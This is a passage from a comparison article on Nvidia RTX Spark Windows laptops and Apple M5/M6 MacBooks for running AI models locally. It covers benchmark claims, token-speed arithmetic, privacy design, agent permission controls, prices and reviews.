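| About 6 times as fast at generating video ("up to 5.4x" on the page) | LTX-2.3, a 22-billion-parameter model, making 121-frame clips at 1280 × 720 pixels |
| Up to 5.1 times as many frames per second in 3D previews | A city scene in Unreal Engine 5 at 2560 × 1440 pixels |

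Microsoft paid the testing company Principled Technologies to run the video and 3D tests. The testers compared several preproduction Windows PCs, including a Surface Laptop Ultra, with a 16-inch MacBook Pro. All the machines had 64 GB of memory.

The video result is impressive, but it covers one model making clips of about five seconds. Microsoft did not state in the footnote how many bits per weight each computer used. Using fewer bits would have made the Nvidia machines faster and might have lowered video quality.

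The 3D result is more misleading. The Windows PCs used Nvidia's DLSS software, which inserted three AI-generated frames after each frame the GPU drew. The testers counted all four, but on the Mac they counted only frames drawn by the GPU. The Windows PCs therefore drew about 5.1 / 4 = 1.3 times as many frames as the Mac. DLSS also let the PCs draw each frame at a lower resolution and then enlarge it. The extra frames make a preview look smoother, but the result does not show that the Nvidia GPU is five times as powerful.

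### Why the first token and later tokens differ

Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the start of the answer. During this time, the model processes the whole prompt. The GPU can use each weight it fetches from memory for many of the prompt's tokens at once, so the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit. jin-trivia's *DGX Spark's last bragging right just got taken away* (2026) gives the same explanation.

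Roughly, the two times are

time to first token = 2*NP* / *F*

time for each later token = *W* / *B*

*N* is the number of active parameters, *P* the number of new tokens in the prompt, and *F* the number of calculations the GPU completes per second. The 2 counts the multiplication and addition that each weight requires. *W* is the size of the active weights and *B* the memory bandwidth. Both formulas omit the work of comparing tokens, which grows with the length of the conversation.

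Suppose an agent running Qwen3.8-27B reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 1,000. Reading takes 540 trillion calculations. If RTX Spark completes 54 trillion per second and the M5 Pro half as many, the first token takes 10 seconds on RTX Spark and 20 on the M5 Pro, which matches Microsoft's claim. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, about 18 GB, from memory. The two chips have almost the same memory bandwidth, so they write at almost the same speed.

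| Chip | Reading 10,000 tokens (assumed speed) | Writing 1,000 tokens (at full bandwidth) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Spark | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| M5 Pro | 20 seconds | 59 seconds | 79 seconds |
| M5 Max | 10 seconds | 29 seconds | 39 seconds |

RTX Spark starts to answer in half the time the M5 Pro takes but finishes only about 11% sooner. Its advantage is larger when an agent reads a lot and writes little. With 50,000 new tokens to read and 500 to write, it would finish 38% sooner. Microsoft's first-token claim is therefore relevant to coding agents, but the benefit depends on the model and the length of the prompt.

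### The M5 Max and the M6

The table's last row is for the M5 Max, the faster chip that Microsoft left out of its comparison. It has up to 40 GPU cores, against up to 20 for the M5 Pro, according to HotHardware's *Apple Unveils MacBook Pro With M5 Pro And M5 Max*. If prompt-reading speed rises in proportion to the number of cores, the M5 Max would take about as long as RTX Spark to produce its first token. It would then generate the rest twice as fast, because its memory has twice the bandwidth.

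In the M5 generation, Apple put a Neural Accelerator, hardware for AI calculations, in each GPU core. Apple (2026) claimed up to four times the AI performance of the previous generation. AI performance had been a weak point of Macs compared with Nvidia's chips, and such a gain would have improved it. HotHardware gives the M5 Pro's memory figures, and Apple (2026) gives the M5 Max's.

| Chip | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum speed with Qwen3.8-27B, tokens per second | Enough memory for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash? |
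|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | 32 GB | 170 GB per second | 9 | No |
| M5 Pro | 64 GB | 307 GB per second | 17 | No |
| RTX Spark (N1X) | 128 GB | 301 GB per second | 17 | Yes |
| M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB per second | 34 | Yes |

These speeds assume that the GPU reads 18 GB of weights for every token. Speculative decoding can raise them on any of the chips.

The M6 is Apple's newest chip but not its fastest for large models. Apple announced it on October 27 in a 14-inch MacBook Pro and claimed up to 25% faster prompt processing than the ordinary M5 (Apple, 2026). A day later, Apple introduced its first touchscreen laptops, which use the M5 Pro and M5 Max (Hall, 2026). The M6 and touchscreen models both went on sale on November 6, so the M5 generation Microsoft chose for its comparison was still current in December. Using the M5 Pro makes RTX Spark look better in text generation, although the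 M5 Pro is a reasonable rival for the 64 GB versions.

### What outsiders found

An independent test from 2025 supports the point about bandwidth. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka ran a 20-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's small desktop and on a Mac Mini with an M4 Pro. The two machines have the same memory bandwidth, and they generated text at about the same speed. The result applies fairly well to RTX Spark, which uses nearly the same chip as Nvidia's desktop.

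A coding agent also uses the CPU to build and test programs. Digital Citizen's *RTX Spark benchmark gives Nvidia a strong first showing* describes an early test in which RTX Spark compiled 212,500 lines of code per second, 54% more than Apple's ordinary M5 but 22% fewer than the fastest M5 Pro. The test predates the finished laptops, so later software may have narrowed the gap with the M5 Pro.

Apple has a clearer advantage in battery life. It claims up to 24 hours for the touchscreen MacBook Pro, while Microsoft claims up to 15 for the Surface Laptop Ultra. Companies choose favorable conditions for their battery tests, but TechRadar also found the Surface's battery life "drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's".

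Reviewers mostly liked the Surface but preferred the Mac. *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* (Bowden, 2026) was the most positive, calling the $6,000 version "so close to being the best MacBook Pro alternative you can buy". *Surface Laptop Ultra review* (Hardawar, 2026) called it the most powerful Surface yet but concluded that it still lagged behind Apple. TechRadar praised its local AI and graphics performance but recommended it only to creative professionals who need both. *'It's a beast, but not at everything'* (Udinmwen, 2026) compared the early reviews and concluded that the laptop met expectations but suited people who were very keen on local AI.

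### Local models and Private Cloud Compute

Apple began dividing AI work between the device and the cloud two years before Microsoft's event. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, reached Macs in October 2024. A local model handles simple requests, such as summarizing a message. For harder ones, the Mac can use Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple runs on servers with its own chips. Apple described the process in 2024:

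1. The Mac selects the data needed for the request and encrypts it for particular servers.
2. It sends the request only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has listed in a public log.
3. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple designed the system so that its own staff cannot read the data either.

Outside researchers can inspect the listed software, so customers don't have to rely entirely on Apple's word. Microsoft's October promise for Copilot depends on the user's permission, which lets the user decide whether a bank statement leaves the PC but not what happens to it in the cloud. Apple's design is stronger for someone who needs a cloud model to read private files.

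Private Cloud Compute protects only requests to the models that Apple runs there. A programmer who uses Claude Code on a Mac sends code to Anthropic, just as a Windows user does. For that programmer, a capable local model offers the same privacy on either system.

### Siri and its outside supplier

Apple's plans for Siri resemble Microsoft's for Copilot. In June 2024, Apple promised a Siri that would draw on a person's messages and files and carry out actions in apps. It postponed these features in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models, and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute.

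Apple depends on Google for its assistant, and Microsoft depends mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple's arrangement lets it keep requests within its own system, while Microsoft can choose among more models.

By late October, Apple was advertising "Siri AI" as part of macOS 27 on its new laptops, while Copilot's local features were still due "in the coming months". Apple seems to have delivered first, though this does not show how well Siri AI works. Andreou's tax task would be a good test of both assistants.

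### What developers can use

In 2025, Apple opened its on-device language model to other companies' apps through a free set of tools called the Foundation Models framework. The model had about 3 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. That is enough to summarize a note but far too little for a coding agent working on a large project.

Microsoft has small local models too. *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Signal65, lists Aion 1.0 Instruct and Aion 1.0 Plan among the models for Windows developers. The report groups them with Microsoft's coding models and several programming tools under one status, "Shipping / coming", so a developer would have to check which were ready.

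Programmers who want a larger model can download an open one on either system and run it in an app such as LM Studio, which Apple showed in its marketing for the M5 Pro and M5 Max. Microsoft's clearest addition is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but Qwen3.8-27B has better published scores and can also run on a Mac.

### How each system limits agents

macOS asks the user before a program opens files in the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, records the screen or controls other programs. These checks apply even if the program's developer has done nothing to support them. On Windows, by contrast, MXC confines only the agents that use it.

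But the Mac grants folder access to a whole app. Once a programmer lets Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, open the Documents folder, an agent running in Terminal can usually open it too. MXC can set different limits for each command. It also works on Macs, so a company can use Microsoft's containers without switching to Windows.

Apple also limits what Siri can do in apps. In the design it announced in 2024, Siri acts through App Intents, which are lists of actions that an app's developer provides. App Intents resemble the connectors in Windows, but Copilot Actions can also operate programs through the screen.

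### Prices and the trade-in offer

The Surface Laptop Ultra has a lower starting price than its closest Apple rival, the 14-inch touchscreen MacBook Pro, but comes with half the Mac's 1 TB of storage. The Surface starts at $2,599.99, while TechRadar gives the Mac's starting price as $2,899. A 1 TB Surface cost $3,199.99 in the Amazon listing shown by Tom's Hardware, about $300 more than the Mac. TechRadar considered the Mac better value because of its storage and screen.

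Starting prices are a poor guide for people who want to run large models, because memory adds so much to the cost. The 128 GB Surface costs $5,899.99 and should be compared with an M5 Max laptop with 128 GB. The Mac's memory has about twice the bandwidth, so the Surface would offer more bandwidth per dollar only if the Mac cost more than $12,000. A buyer who generates video or depends on CUDA might still prefer the Surface at a similar price.

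Apple's prices were rising too. *Apple just raised the ceiling for a Pro laptop to $2000* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the M6 MacBook Pro starts at $1,999, up from $1,599 for the M5 version at launch. The M6 model is the cheaper choice for someone who only wants to run small local models, but its 32 GB memory limit rules out larger ones.

From October 7 to November 23, Microsoft offered up to $1,000 to people who bought a Surface Laptop Ultra and traded in a MacBook Pro. The offer applied only in Microsoft's online stores in the United States and Canada, and the maximum in Canada was CAD 1,300. The amount depended on which Surface the customer bought and how much the old Mac was worth. The Mac had to work, hold a charge and come with its original charger, and the customer had to mail it within 15 days of completing the online claim.

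The full $1,000 would reduce the price of the 128 GB version by 17%. Owners of a recent MacBook Pro would first have had to compare the offer with their laptop's resale value. The promotion shows that Microsoft wanted Mac owners to switch, but how many did was unconfirmed in early December. A count of completed trade-ins would help estimate the number, though it would miss buyers who kept their old Macs.

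### What analysts expected

Before the laptops went on sale, HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* predicted that RTX Spark would "definitely" be better for local AI but probably not for battery life. The reviews support the battery prediction, but the AI prediction is too simple because the two chips should generate text at nearly the same speed.

IDC (2026) argued in June that the case for local AI was mostly financial. It expected open models on RTX Spark machines to be good enough for useful agents but noted that the best models remained in the cloud. Its arguments about money and open models apply equally to a Mac with enough memory, so they support running AI locally more than choosing Windows.

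Price may limit Microsoft's chances of repeating Apple's success with the M1. Creative Bloq's *Will Nvidia RTX Spark laptops end the Mac vs Windows debate* pointed out that Apple started with an affordable laptop, while Nvidia started with expensive ones. Developers had good reason to adapt their programs for the M1 because so many people could afford an M1 laptop. Nvidia and Microsoft have to persuade developers to do the same for far fewer customers, at least until cheaper RTX Spark computers appear.
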